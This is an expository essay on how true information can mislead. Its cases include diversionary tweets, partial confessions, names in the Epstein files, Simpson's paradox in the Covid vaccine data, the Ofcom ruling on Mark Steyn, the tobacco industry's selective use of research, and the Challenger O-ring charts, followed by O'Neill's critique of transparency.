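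Figdor doubts that a false picture of science is the main reason trust is fragile. People can now choose among scientific bodies, television channels, websites and friends on social media, and will accept a scientific claim only if they rank scientists above these rivals. Openness is one way to earn that rank, because it treats the audience with respect. John objects to wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as something to manipulate, and Figdor adds that his own objection applies equally to the shepherd who invents a pack of wolves.

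Well-leading also assumes that experts deserve trust. The statistician Keith O'Rourke doubts that this holds in his own field. In *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (2018), he recalls researchers who ignored his concerns about their analysis because a more senior statistician had assured them that a dubious method was correct. They deferred to an expert, as John's model recommends, and had no way of telling that the expert was wrong.

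The evidence on whether openness reduces trust is mixed. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, but their paper was about how scientists present evidence, while the emails exposed how scientists behave in private. According to *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), trust rises when scientists are open about good news and falls when they are open about bad news, because the public idealises science. Hyde (2025), in *There is a cost to being honest about science*, recommends correcting that ideal by teaching people that scientists are fallible but can still do good work. John could reply that this would take years, and that people have to make decisions about the climate in the meantime.

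### Distraction as a way of changing the news

A scandal can displace other news even when readers understand what it shows, because newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time. A discloser can wait for a day when the public is paying attention to something else, but a politician with a large enough audience may be able to draw attention away himself.

Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion in the age of social media*, looked for signs of this in Donald Trump's first two years as president. Robert Mueller was then investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links with Trump's campaign. The researchers counted how often the *New York Times* and ABC's evening news mentioned Russia or Mueller each day, and how often Trump tweeted about jobs, China and immigration, three subjects he was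 happy to discuss.

When coverage of the investigation rose, Trump tweeted more about the other subjects. Every five additional ABC headlines about the investigation went with about one more mention of those subjects in his tweets, and each mention went with about 0.4 fewer uses of the words "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *New York Times*. The pattern did not appear for topics that posed no political threat to Trump, such as Brexit, which makes it less likely that he tweeted more whenever there was a lot of news.

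The study is better evidence that the tweets and the coverage followed a pattern than that Trump planned it. Because nobody assigned the tweets at random, something else may have affected both the tweets and the coverage. Trump may have tweeted about China because he was annoyed, without meaning to distract anyone. The researchers also measured coverage, not what the public knew. A distracting statement can displace coverage whether or not it is true, but a true one is more useful to a discloser who wants to avoid a correction.

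In *Scandal Potential*, Nyhan (2015) found that US presidents from 1977 to 2008 were more likely to face a scandal when they were unpopular with supporters of the opposing party, and less likely when the news was crowded with other big stories. He dated the start of each scandal to the first front-page story in which a *Washington Post* reporter called the controversy a scandal.

A voter who judges governments by how many scandals they have could therefore be badly misled. If two presidents have equally dishonest officials, the one who governs during a run of wars and hurricanes will probably look cleaner. Nyhan's results cannot show which scandals would have vanished in a busier week. His measure also depends on when journalists choose to use the word "scandal", and opponents may hold back their accusations during a national emergency. Even so, his findings suggest that important news can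 crowd out a scandal that deserved attention, just as a scandal can crowd out important news.

### The partial confession

Someone with a serious secret can draw attention away from it by confessing to something smaller. Spies call this a limited hangout. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA official, said intelligence officers do this when their cover story has failed. They admit part of the truth, and sometimes volunteer it, but hold back the most damaging facts. The public is usually so interested in the admission that it does not look any further.

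Suppose the engineer truthfully admits to the dinner and apologises, but does not mention that he owns shares in the construction company. Residents assume that a man who was willing to embarrass himself has told them everything, just as, in Grice's account, listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as they need. The confession also gives reporters the answer they were looking for. If he had said nothing, they might have kept investigating and found the shares.

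Experiments give some support to the idea that partial confessions are persuasive. In *"I Cheated, But Only a Little"*, Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) gave people a chance to cheat for money and then to confess. Many confessed to only part of what they had done, especially those who had cheated as much as possible. They expected this to be more believable than not confessing, and it was. But they felt worse afterwards than people who confessed fully or not at all.

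The phrase became famous through the Watergate scandal, which began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. On 22 March 1973, President Nixon and his aides discussed how much to reveal, and one of them, John Ehrlichman, called the plan a "modified limited hang out". A report to the Senate committee investigating the affair would have said that nobody in the White House was involved. The plan therefore combined a partial admission with a false statement, whereas the engineer misleads residents without saying anything false.

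Outsiders can't easily tell a limited hangout from an honest first statement by someone who is still finding out what happened. Calling every incomplete confession a limited hangout would itself be an insinuation. The best evidence is usually what the person knew when they confessed and whether they warned that more might come out.

### What a name in the Epstein files shows

A person's name can appear in a genuine document without revealing much about them, as the US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein show. Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. Many people expected the files to include a list of men to whom he had supplied victims, but in July 2025 the department said it had found no "client list".

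In November 2025, Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the Justice Department to publish its unclassified records on the case. The act barred the department from withholding records to spare anyone embarrassment. The department began publishing in December, and on 30 January 2026 it released more than three million further pages. It warned that some material might be fake, because the release included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI.

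A name can get into such a collection in many ways:

| Where the name appears | What it may show | What it does not show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Contact book | Somebody wrote down the person's details | That the person ever met Epstein |
| Flight log | Somebody listed the person as a passenger | What the person did or knew |
| Email | The person wrote to Epstein, or he wrote to them | Any wrongdoing, unless the contents support it |
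| News article | A journalist mentioned the person | Any contact with Epstein |
| Tip from the public | Somebody made an allegation | That the allegation is true |
| Police photo line-up | Investigators needed a photograph | Any connection with the case |

The last row has a real example. In February 2026, a member of Congress read six men's names from the Epstein files aloud in the House of Representatives. Four of them turned out to have no known connection with Epstein, and were in the files only because investigators had used their photographs in a line-up.

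The act also required the department to give Congress a list of the government officials and other politically prominent people named in the files. The department sent a list of about 300 names the same month. In its covering letter, it explained that some of these people had been in direct contact with Epstein or his associate, while others appeared only in material such as press reports. But the department did not indicate on the list who belonged to which group. The list included a singer who had died in 1970, when Epstein was 17.

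Such a list is easy to misread. Suppose, in a different and invented case, that 20 of a city's 500,000 adults take part in a fraud, and that the police files name 5,000 of those adults, including all 20. The chance of being guilty is 0.004 per cent for a randomly chosen adult (20 in 500,000) and 0.4 per cent for one named in the files (20 in 5,000). A newspaper could truthfully report that people named in the files are 100 times as likely to be guilty as a randomly chosen adult, or that 99.6 per cent of them are innocent. Readers who saw only the first statement would probably suspect far too many people.

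The files are still worth examining, even though most of the people named in them are innocent. If 40 of the 5,000 people received unexplained payments, and all 20 fraudsters were among them, half of those who received a payment would be guilty. A reader therefore needs to know what was written about a person, who wrote it and whether other evidence supports it. Someone searching the collection can easily find a name without learning any of this.

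Searching for famous names can also distract readers from other questions. The Epstein files include records of how police and prosecutors handled allegations over many years, and these matter whether or not a celebrity appears in them. The release exposed some victims' identities, and the department had to withdraw thousands of documents in February 2026 after the victims' lawyers complained.

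## Facts disclosed without their causal links

A causal link is missing when a discloser presents two facts together without explaining how they are connected, so readers have to guess. A reader who finds a name in the Epstein files similarly has to guess how it got there. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory opened in May and that by August 40 people in the village had asthma. Both statements may be true, but most readers will conclude that the factory made people ill. If 40 people already had asthma in April, the newspaper has left out the most important fact.

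Readers have good reasons for making such inferences. On Grice's account, they assume that a cooperative writer mentions the factory because it is relevant to the asthma. They also want an explanation. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) note that, according to psychologists who study causal reasoning, people make sense of regular patterns by fitting them into causal stories. This habit usually leads to the right conclusion. Someone who reads that a lorry skidded and that there was ice on the road will correctly infer that the ice caused the skid, even if the report never says so.

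### Three kinds of missing link

Suppose a tutoring company wants parents to believe that its maths lessons work. It could mislead them with true statements in at least three ways.

- **An omitted common cause:** The company says that its pupils score 12 marks more in the exam than other pupils. Parents credit the lessons, but families who can afford a tutor also have other advantages, and their children would have scored 12 marks more anyway. Lessig's readers make this mistake if they assume that a donation bought a vote when the politician's existing views attracted the donation and also decided the vote.
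- **An omitted comparison group:** The company says that nine in ten of its pupils pass. This sounds impressive until parents learn that nine in ten of all pupils pass.
- **An omitted mechanism:** The company runs a fair trial, which shows that the lessons really do raise marks by 12. Parents assume that their children now understand more maths. In fact, the tutors make pupils memorise answers to questions that the examiners reuse, which will not help them with next year's course.

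Parents could correct for the omitted comparison by looking up the national pass rate. Correcting for an omitted common cause is harder, because somebody has to compare pupils from similar families. More data on exam marks would not reveal the mechanism, since parents already correctly believe that the lessons raise marks. To understand the mechanism, they would need to know what happens in the lessons or see how the pupils do on unfamiliar questions.

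In medicine, omitting a mechanism can lead to deaths. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a class of heart drugs that were very effective at reducing irregular heartbeats in studies. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the drugs would prevent heart failure. Later studies that measured deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them.

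### Israel's vaccinated patients

In August 2021, many news reports and social media posts pointed out that nearly 60 per cent of Israelis in hospital with severe Covid were fully vaccinated. Some people took this as proof that the vaccine had stopped working. The percentage was correct. In *Israeli data* (2021), the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris reanalysed the government's figures for 15 August. Of 515 patients with severe cases, 301 had received two doses of the Pfizer vaccine, or 58.4 per cent.

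The percentage leaves out a comparison with Israelis who were not in hospital. If everybody in a country were vaccinated, every patient would be vaccinated, however good the vaccine was. In Israel, about 5.6 million residents aged 12 or over were fully vaccinated and 1.3 million were unvaccinated, so the vaccinated made up 81 per cent of the two groups. If the vaccine had done nothing and both groups had otherwise faced the same risk, about 81 per cent of the patients would have been vaccinated too. The actual figure was 58 per cent, which suggests that the vaccine was giving some protection.

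Dividing cases by people gives a fairer comparison. There were 16.4 severe cases per 100,000 unvaccinated people and 5.3 per 100,000 vaccinated people. Morris measured effectiveness like this:

effectiveness = 1 − (rate among the vaccinated ÷ rate among the unvaccinated)

With unrounded rates, this comes to 67.5 per cent. But earlier reports had put the vaccine's protection against severe disease above 95 per cent, so it still seemed to have weakened badly. Splitting the same people by age changes the picture:

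| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 43 cases in 1.12 million people (3.9 per 100,000) | 11 cases in 3.5 million people (0.3 per 100,000) | 91.8% |
| Over 50 | 171 cases in 186,000 people (91.9 per 100,000) | 290 cases in 2.13 million people (13.6 per 100,000) | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 214 cases in 1.3 million people (16.4 per 100,000) | 301 cases in 5.6 million people (5.3 per 100,000) | 67.5% |

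A vaccine was 92 per cent effective in the young and 85 per cent effective in the old, yet only 67.5 per cent effective overall, because age affected both who got vaccinated and who fell seriously ill. Among unvaccinated people, those over 50 were 23.6 times as likely as younger people to have a severe case. People over 50 made up 38 per cent of the vaccinated group but only 14 per cent of the unvaccinated group. The overall figure therefore comes from comparing a vaccinated group with a much younger unvaccinated one.

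To remove the effect of age, suppose that the vaccinated group had been as young as the unvaccinated one, with 85.7 per cent under 50. Its rate would then have been:

0.857 × 0.3 + 0.143 × 13.6 ≈ 2.2 per 100,000

This is about 87 per cent lower than the unvaccinated rate of 16.4. As expected, that reduction lies between the effectiveness figures for the two age groups.

Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox. Strictly, the term applies only when combining groups reverses a relationship, whereas the Israeli total made the vaccine look weaker but still useful. English figures from the same month did make vaccination look harmful. According to *Simpson's paradox strikes again* (2021), among people with confirmed Delta infections, 0.86 per cent of the fully vaccinated had died, compared with 0.17 per cent of the unvaccinated. Readers who didn't know the patients' ages could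 conclude that vaccination made an infection five times as deadly.

Morris's figures cover only people in hospital on one day, and they do not adjust for other illnesses or for people's jobs. Many of the unvaccinated had already had Covid, which gave them some immunity, so the figures may understate how much the vaccine helped someone who had never been infected. The figures also use only two broad age groups. When Morris used narrower ones, effectiveness was 81.1 per cent for people in their eighties and at least 88.7 per cent for every other group.

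Totals can also make a vaccine look more effective than it is. Morris warns that US figures for the whole of 2021 included a huge winter wave, when almost nobody had been able to get vaccinated. Nearly all the patients from those months were unvaccinated, but that is little evidence of how well the vaccine worked.

Splitting the data can also mislead. Splitting by age makes sense because age influences both vaccination and illness, and vaccination cannot change anyone's age. But if an analyst looked only at people ill enough to need oxygen, and the vaccine worked mainly by keeping people from getting that ill, the comparison would hide most of the vaccine's benefit. To choose the right comparison, a reader needs to know something about what causes what, as well as the case counts.

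### Mark Steyn's "only one conclusion"

On 21 April 2022, Mark Steyn opened his programme on the British television channel GB News with a monologue about Covid boosters, using official figures from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said that roughly half the population had received a third dose, and that those who had were more likely to be infected, go to hospital or die. He told viewers there was "only one conclusion from those numbers", which was that the booster had failed and had exposed people to greater risk.

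This has the same structure as the Israeli example. Britain had offered boosters first to older and more vulnerable people, who were more likely to die of Covid with or without a third dose. The UKHSA had anticipated the mistake and warned in its reports against using the raw data to estimate how well the vaccines worked, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differed in their risks, their behaviour and how often they took tests. Steyn's programme left out the warning.

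Four viewers complained to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator (Tobitt, 2023, *GB News broke Ofcom rules with Mark Steyn's misleading Covid-19 comments*). Ofcom (2023) ruled that the programme had materially misled its audience, in breach of Rule 2.2 of the Broadcasting Code. According to Advanced Television's *Ofcom*, the regulator took into account how definitively Steyn had stated his interpretation, that nobody on the programme had properly challenged it, and that viewers might have made decisions about their health because of it.

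Steyn's defenders could say that he only gave his opinion. He told viewers so during the programme, and an on-screen banner read "Mark's take on the vaccine debate". GB News said the show was guilty of nothing worse than "a rather forceful tone". The opinion defence has some merit, because people can reasonably disagree about what figures mean, and a regulator that punished every disputed interpretation would protect official statistics from criticism. Ofcom itself said broadcasters were free to question government statistics and that doing so could be in the public interest.

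Steyn challenged Ofcom's decisions in the High Court, and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed his case in July 2024. Jersey Evening Post's *Former GB News presenter loses High Court battle to quash Ofcom decisions* quotes her finding that Ofcom was "entitled to conclude" that he had broken its rules. In *Whose line is it anyway?*, Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, discusses her reasoning about the vaccine figures. The judge accepted that people may use statistics to provoke and to challenge the status quo, but said Ofcom could insist that the statistics "should not be misused so as to mislead". The programme had simply compared the groups, which the UKHSA had warned against in its caveats. Humpherson concludes that presenting statistics misleadingly cannot be excused as a matter of opinion.

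The judge was deciding whether Ofcom had acted lawfully, not how well boosters worked. Calling Steyn's remarks an opinion does not settle the matter, though. "I don't trust the booster campaign" is an opinion, but "There is only one conclusion from those numbers" is a claim about what the evidence supports. That claim was wrong, because differences in age and health between the groups could also have explained the figures. Steyn could have shown the same figures, repeated the UKHSA's warning and explained why he disagreed with it. In October 2024, a court ordered him to pay £50,000 towards Ofcom's legal costs, according to *Former GB News presenter ordered to pay Ofcom £50,000 in legal costs* (Siddique, 2024).

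### Accurate stories about vaccines on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tried to measure and compare the effects of misleading but unflagged material and outright falsehoods on Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged some posts as false or misleading. Many unflagged stories also made people doubt the vaccine, and most of these came from mainstream news outlets.

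The researchers defined a story's impact as a combination of how many people saw it and how much it changed the mind of someone who did. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they measured how vaccine stories affected people's intention to get vaccinated. The more strongly a story implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health, the more it lowered that intention. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend these results to 13,206 links about vaccines shared on Facebook.

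Flagged falsehoods did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw them. The unflagged stories reached so many more people that the researchers estimated their total impact at 46 times that of the flagged ones. In a hypothetical example, a falsehood that puts off 2 per cent of the one million people who see it deters 20,000 people, while a true story that puts off only 0.5 per cent of 100 million people deters 500,000.

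Stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. Such a story can be accurate in every detail, but it usually leaves out a comparison group. Suppose that one in 1,000 people of a certain age dies in an ordinary year, and that 10 million people of that age get vaccinated. Even if the vaccine is harmless, this many of them will die within two weeks of the injection:

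10,000,000 × 0.001 × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 385

A reporter could write 385 true stories about people who died soon after vaccination. A reader would need to know whether more people died than usual, which no single story can show.

The figure of 46 is an estimate with several weak points. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they got vaccinated. The researchers predicted the effects of most of the 13,206 links from the links' ratings instead of testing each one, and people may react differently to a story on Facebook than in a study. The researchers also made an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged material, but this is even less certain because it also depends on how often intentions turn into action. Fact-checkers can miss falsehoods, so some of the unflagged stories may have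 been false. The main finding is still plausible, because exposure to flagged and unflagged stories differed so much that the estimates of persuasion would have to be badly wrong to reverse it.

### How tobacco companies used sound research

The newspapers that reported deaths after vaccination probably didn't mean to discourage anyone, but tobacco companies set out to use genuine research to confuse the public. In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six US companies agreed to counter such findings with other research. They set up a research committee, which soon sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising favourable findings. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this plan the Tobacco Strategy.

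Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether such a plan could work without any false or badly conducted research. In their model, scientists compare two options. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but nobody knows this, and the scientists think it may be slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it several times and share their results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone who sees the results updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model also includes policymakers, who start out doubting B. They do no research and learn only from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that makes B look worse than A and withholds the rest.

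In many versions of the model, the scientists correctly agreed that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. A calculation with one set of numbers shows why. Suppose there are 20 scientists who each test B ten times, and B succeeds 55 per cent of the time. By chance, about 26 per cent of their studies will have more failures than successes. What matters under Bayes' rule here is the number of successes minus the number of failures:

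- An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it adds 1 in favour of B.
- A study that the propagandist selects has about three more failures than successes on average, so it takes away 3.
- About five of the 20 studies in each round suit the propagandist, and together they take away nearly 16.

A policymaker who listens to ten scientists therefore gets 10 in favour of B and nearly 16 against it in an average round. The longer this goes on, the more confident she becomes in the wrong answer. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to reach the right answer.

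Small studies help the propagandist because they give misleading results more often. If each study included 100 tests instead of ten, only about 13 per cent of studies would favour A, and with 1,000 tests fewer than one in 1,000 would. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Hiring more scientists does not necessarily help, because if a policymaker can still listen to only ten of them, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

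In another version, the propagandist pays for honest studies and publishes only those that suit him. Someone who can afford 1,000 tests does best to run each as a separate study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them if B succeeds 55 per cent of the time. This works too, but it costs more than sharing other people's results and is easier to discredit. Even a well-meaning journalist can have a similar but milder effect. When the model's journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

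The policymakers in this model follow Bayes' rule, but they take the propagandist's evidence at face value, as if he had reported every result. A policymaker who knew how he chose his results would largely discount them. Weatherall and colleagues accept that people might learn to do this, but warn that some sensible-looking methods of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. The model also cannot prove that the Tobacco Strategy delayed regulation, because other factors could also have delayed it. Smoking was already part of everyday life, even among doctors and legislators, and the tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money.

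The tobacco companies' support for the cancer researcher Wilhelm Hueper fits this model less neatly, because they did not have to hide any of his results. Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies valued his work because it drew attention to a cause of lung cancer other than smoking. Philosophers of science have since called this tactic industrial distraction.

Suppose that 100 people in a town die of lung cancer, and that smoking caused 85 of the deaths and asbestos caused five. A study proves that asbestos causes lung cancer. A reader who knows only that both are proven causes may blame them about equally, or wonder whether asbestos explains the deaths she used to blame on cigarettes. The study supports neither conclusion, because proving one cause does not disprove another. She needs to know how many deaths each cause accounts for, but a tobacco company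 can promote the asbestos research without mentioning those numbers.

### How true data can support opposite stories

Readers of Hueper's research can go wrong because they misunderstand how the causes are related. Eliaz and Spiegler model this kind of mistake. They treat a political narrative as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. People who accept a narrative look up the true statistics for each arrow and combine them according to the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, they can reach a false conclusion from accurate numbers.

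In one of the paper's examples, a country wants a hostile regime to fall and is deciding whether to take a tough or a soft line on it. The country's policy actually makes no difference to whether the regime falls. The table applies the example's assumptions to 100 past cases, half tough and half soft.

| Policy and mood in the rival country | Regime fell | Regime survived |
|---|---|---|
| Tough policy, weak nationalism | 25 | 0 |
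| Tough policy, strong nationalism | 0 | 25 |
| Soft policy, weak nationalism | 25 | 25 |

The regime fell in 25 of the 50 tough cases and 25 of the 50 soft ones, so anyone who compared the two policies directly would see that they did equally well. But supporters of a soft policy can tell this story:

policy → nationalism → survival of the regime

Advocates of a soft policy say that a tough policy stirs up nationalism, which keeps the regime in power. Nationalism was always weak under a soft policy, and the regime fell in 50 of the 75 cases in which nationalism was weak. They conclude that a soft policy will bring the regime down 67 per cent of the time. A tough policy leaves nationalism weak only half the time, so by the same reasoning it will bring the regime down only 33 per cent of the time.

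Supporters of a tough policy draw the arrows differently:

policy → survival of the regime ← nationalism

They assume that nationalism rises and falls by itself and that its weakness gives the country an opportunity. Nationalism was weak in 75 of the 100 cases, and the regime fell whenever a tough policy coincided with weak nationalism, so they conclude that toughness will work 75 per cent of the time. A soft policy succeeded in only half the cases with weak nationalism, so they expect it to work 37.5 per cent of the time.

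Both sides draw wrong conclusions from correct figures in the same table. The soft side assumes that nationalism keeps the regime in power, but the two occur together because of other factors that its diagram omits. The tough side overlooks that nationalism was strong only when policy was tough. Each side's figures would disprove the other's diagram, but people who look only at the numbers their own story highlights will not notice.

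Eliaz and Spiegler add that people choose the most hopeful story available. As a policy becomes more common, the story supporting it becomes less hopeful, and the opposing story becomes more attractive. The two stories are equally attractive when the country takes a tough line about 59 per cent of the time. Each then implies a 71 per cent success rate for its own policy, although the true rate is still 50 per cent. On this account, publishing more accurate statistics would not necessarily end a political disagreement, because both sides can fit them into their diagrams.

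The model's assumption about hope is harder to accept than its arithmetic. It may suit voters, who lose little by believing something comforting about foreign policy, but in the Facebook study it was frightening stories about vaccines that changed people's intentions. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on causal thinking, says the model's empirical accuracy is still contested. *Competing Narratives in Action*, by Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, offers some support. It studied which stories about the risk of infection people believed, found that conflicting information influenced whether they switched, and explained the results with a model in which people's wishes affect their beliefs. But a wrong diagram can mislead people even if hope is not why they believe it, since someone who believed the tough side's diagram for any other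 reason would still arrive at 75 per cent.

### The Challenger charts

People can leave out a causal link even when they are trying to prevent a disaster. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, when the forecast was 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). They feared that the cold would make the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, too stiff to seal in time. NASA asked the company to reconsider, and Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. A joint failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

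That evening, the engineers and managers had discussed damage to O-rings on earlier flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights made the pattern clear:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
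|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 (100%) |

If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 24, regardless of temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest would be damaged would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. But the undamaged warm flights were clearly an important comparison, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the full record.

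In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers for how they presented the risk of launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. None of their 13 charts plotted seal damage against temperature. The charts gave temperatures for only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and hot gas had leaked past a seal on both, so managers could reply that the problem also occurred in warm weather. Tufte drew a graph of all the flights that showed damage rising as the temperature fell. If the engineers had shown it, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

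Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that this was unfair. Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers who had opposed the launch, so he had a personal interest in the dispute, but he also knew what information the engineers had. According to the article, they could not have drawn Tufte's graph because they had O-ring temperatures for only those two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and had received none of it. Robison and colleagues added that Tufte's graph mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which could differ by more than 10°F.

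They also argued that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' main worry, which was that gas would leak past a seal before it closed. His graph combined several kinds of damage into one score. Some gas had leaked on the 75°F flight, leaving light grey soot over an arc of 30 to 40 degrees. On the 53°F flight, the soot was black and covered arcs of 80 degrees on one joint and 110 degrees on another. A laboratory test had suggested why. When the engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

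The engineers had evidence of a mechanism but lacked the comparison group that would have made it convincing. Their evidence was also mixed, because O-rings had held in four ground tests at 47 to 50°F. They therefore argued more cautiously that nobody should launch at temperatures so far below any at which the shuttle had flown. Robison and colleagues say that NASA responded by expecting the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

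Robison and colleagues make a strong case that the engineers were not to blame for the missing data, though they concede that the presentation could have been better. Tufte's point about the graph still holds, since somebody at NASA could have found the launch temperatures and plotted them. It is less certain that the graph would have stopped the launch. The managers rejected a clear recommendation from the engineers, and the Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected.

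## Accessible information that its audience cannot assess

Suppose that Morton Thiokol had published all its engineers' evidence about O-rings on the evening before the Challenger launch. Anyone could have read it, but few people could have told whether it justified a delay. They would have had to know how much a laboratory test on rubber reveals about a rocket, and whether the engineers or their managers were better judges of that. In BBC radio's annual Reith Lectures in 2002, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that modern institutions often give the public information it cannot assess.

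### Why openness does not prevent deception

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill (2002) notes that nobody can guarantee that a surgeon, a bank or a water company will keep its promises. People therefore have to trust others, and the difficulty is trusting the right ones. Deception makes this harder, but secrecy often does not. Relatives who trust each other seldom exchange bank statements, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors keep secrets. Publishing information ends secrecy, but an institution can still deceive people with what it publishes. Openness may even encourage deception, because people may be less truthful when they know the public will read their words.

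To avoid being deceived, people have to check what others tell them. O'Neill thinks they place their trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and test whether that source is honest and reliable. In conversation they can do this by asking questions. Socrates distrusted writing because readers cannot question a book, and O'Neill says the same problem is acute when reports circulate online with no one clearly responsible for them. Reading several newspapers helps little, since they often copy one another.

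Trusting more would be no better. Bernie Madoff, whom O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) mention in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, cheated hundreds of investors out of billions of dollars, and his clients should have trusted him less.

O'Neill also notes that reported distrust in Britain grew during the same years as openness. This is weak evidence that openness reduced trust, partly because, as she observes, people who tell pollsters they distrust the police and hospital consultants still call the police when trouble threatens and get cross when hospitals delay their operations. If polls cannot show that trust fell, they cannot show that openness reduced it. Her argument doesn't depend on the polls, because it rests on the difference between publishing a fact and enabling somebody to check it. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she calls transparency an effective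 antidote to secrecy, but says it requires too little for effective communication. An institution can satisfy a transparency rule by putting a document online, even if nobody can use it.

### Three conditions for useful information

O'Neill wrote in The Independent that people who communicate must try to be "accessible or intelligible" to their audience, and must aim to let that audience assess what they say. It helps to treat accessible, intelligible and assessable as three separate conditions, because information can meet one and fail the next. Suppose a patient needs a heart operation and wants to know how good her surgeon, Mr Hall, is.

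Information is accessible if its audience can obtain it. If a hospital keeps its surgeons' patient death rates in an internal file, patients have no access to them.

Information is intelligible if its audience can understand it. The hospital might put the death rates online in a spreadsheet with a column headed "O/E mort. (risk-adj.)". The patient can download the spreadsheet but doesn't know what the column means.

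Information is assessable if its audience can check it and judge what conclusions it supports. The hospital might replace the spreadsheet with a sentence saying that 98 per cent of Mr Hall's patients survive, compared with 96 per cent for the average surgeon. The patient understands this, but she can't tell whether Mr Hall is unusually skilful or turns away the sickest patients, or whether anyone outside the hospital checked the figures. The hospital could help her by comparing his results with those of surgeons whose patients were equally ill, naming the outside body that checked the figures, and giving her a phone number for questions.

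The sentence is more likely than the spreadsheet to deceive the patient. Someone who can't read a spreadsheet usually knows she has learned nothing from it, whereas the sentence gives her a belief about her surgeon. If Mr Hall's figures are good because he avoids difficult cases, that belief is false even though the sentence is true. She therefore needs to be able to check both the figures and the conclusion she draws from them.

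Whether information meets these conditions also depends on the audience. A heart specialist could probably read the spreadsheet and might learn more from it than from the sentence.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, applied similar conditions to research data in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. O'Neill was a member of the group that wrote it. The report called for "intelligent openness", meaning that data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable by other researchers for new purposes. To assess a claim in the report's sense, readers need to know things like who paid for the research and whether the researchers had other interests at stake. One of its examples is a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany in 2011. Scientists released the bacterium's genome, and specialists in several countries began analysing it within days. Shoppers could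 not have learned from the same file which vegetables were safe.

Governments often fail to meet the second condition. In *Towards a sociology of institutional transparency*, the sociologist Sarah Moore (2018) argues that schemes for publishing public sector data online routinely put visibility ahead of intelligibility. They treat the state as a collection of plain facts that anyone can look up, and neglect the role of communication in trust. She says the result is a one-way openness that "obscures more than it reveals". In *Why risky and amoral 'transparency' fails as a lone ethical concept*, Bowen (2025) reviewed the literature and found that scholars in various disciplines, not only sociology and philosophy, share these doubts.

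### Accurate measures of the wrong thing

Institutions can make information easy to check by publishing numbers, such as exam results, crime clear-up rates and hospital waiting lists. O'Neill objects that officials choose these performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, not because they accurately measure quality. A school can improve its results by switching to an easier exam, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on quick procedures.

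Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of surgery available. Its waiting list has 200 people who want a harmless mole removed, which takes half an hour, and 50 who need a new hip, which takes two hours. If it treats the moles first, the list falls from 250 people to 50. If it treats the hips first, the list falls only to 200. The first choice looks four times as good in a league table, even though the 50 people who can barely walk are still waiting.

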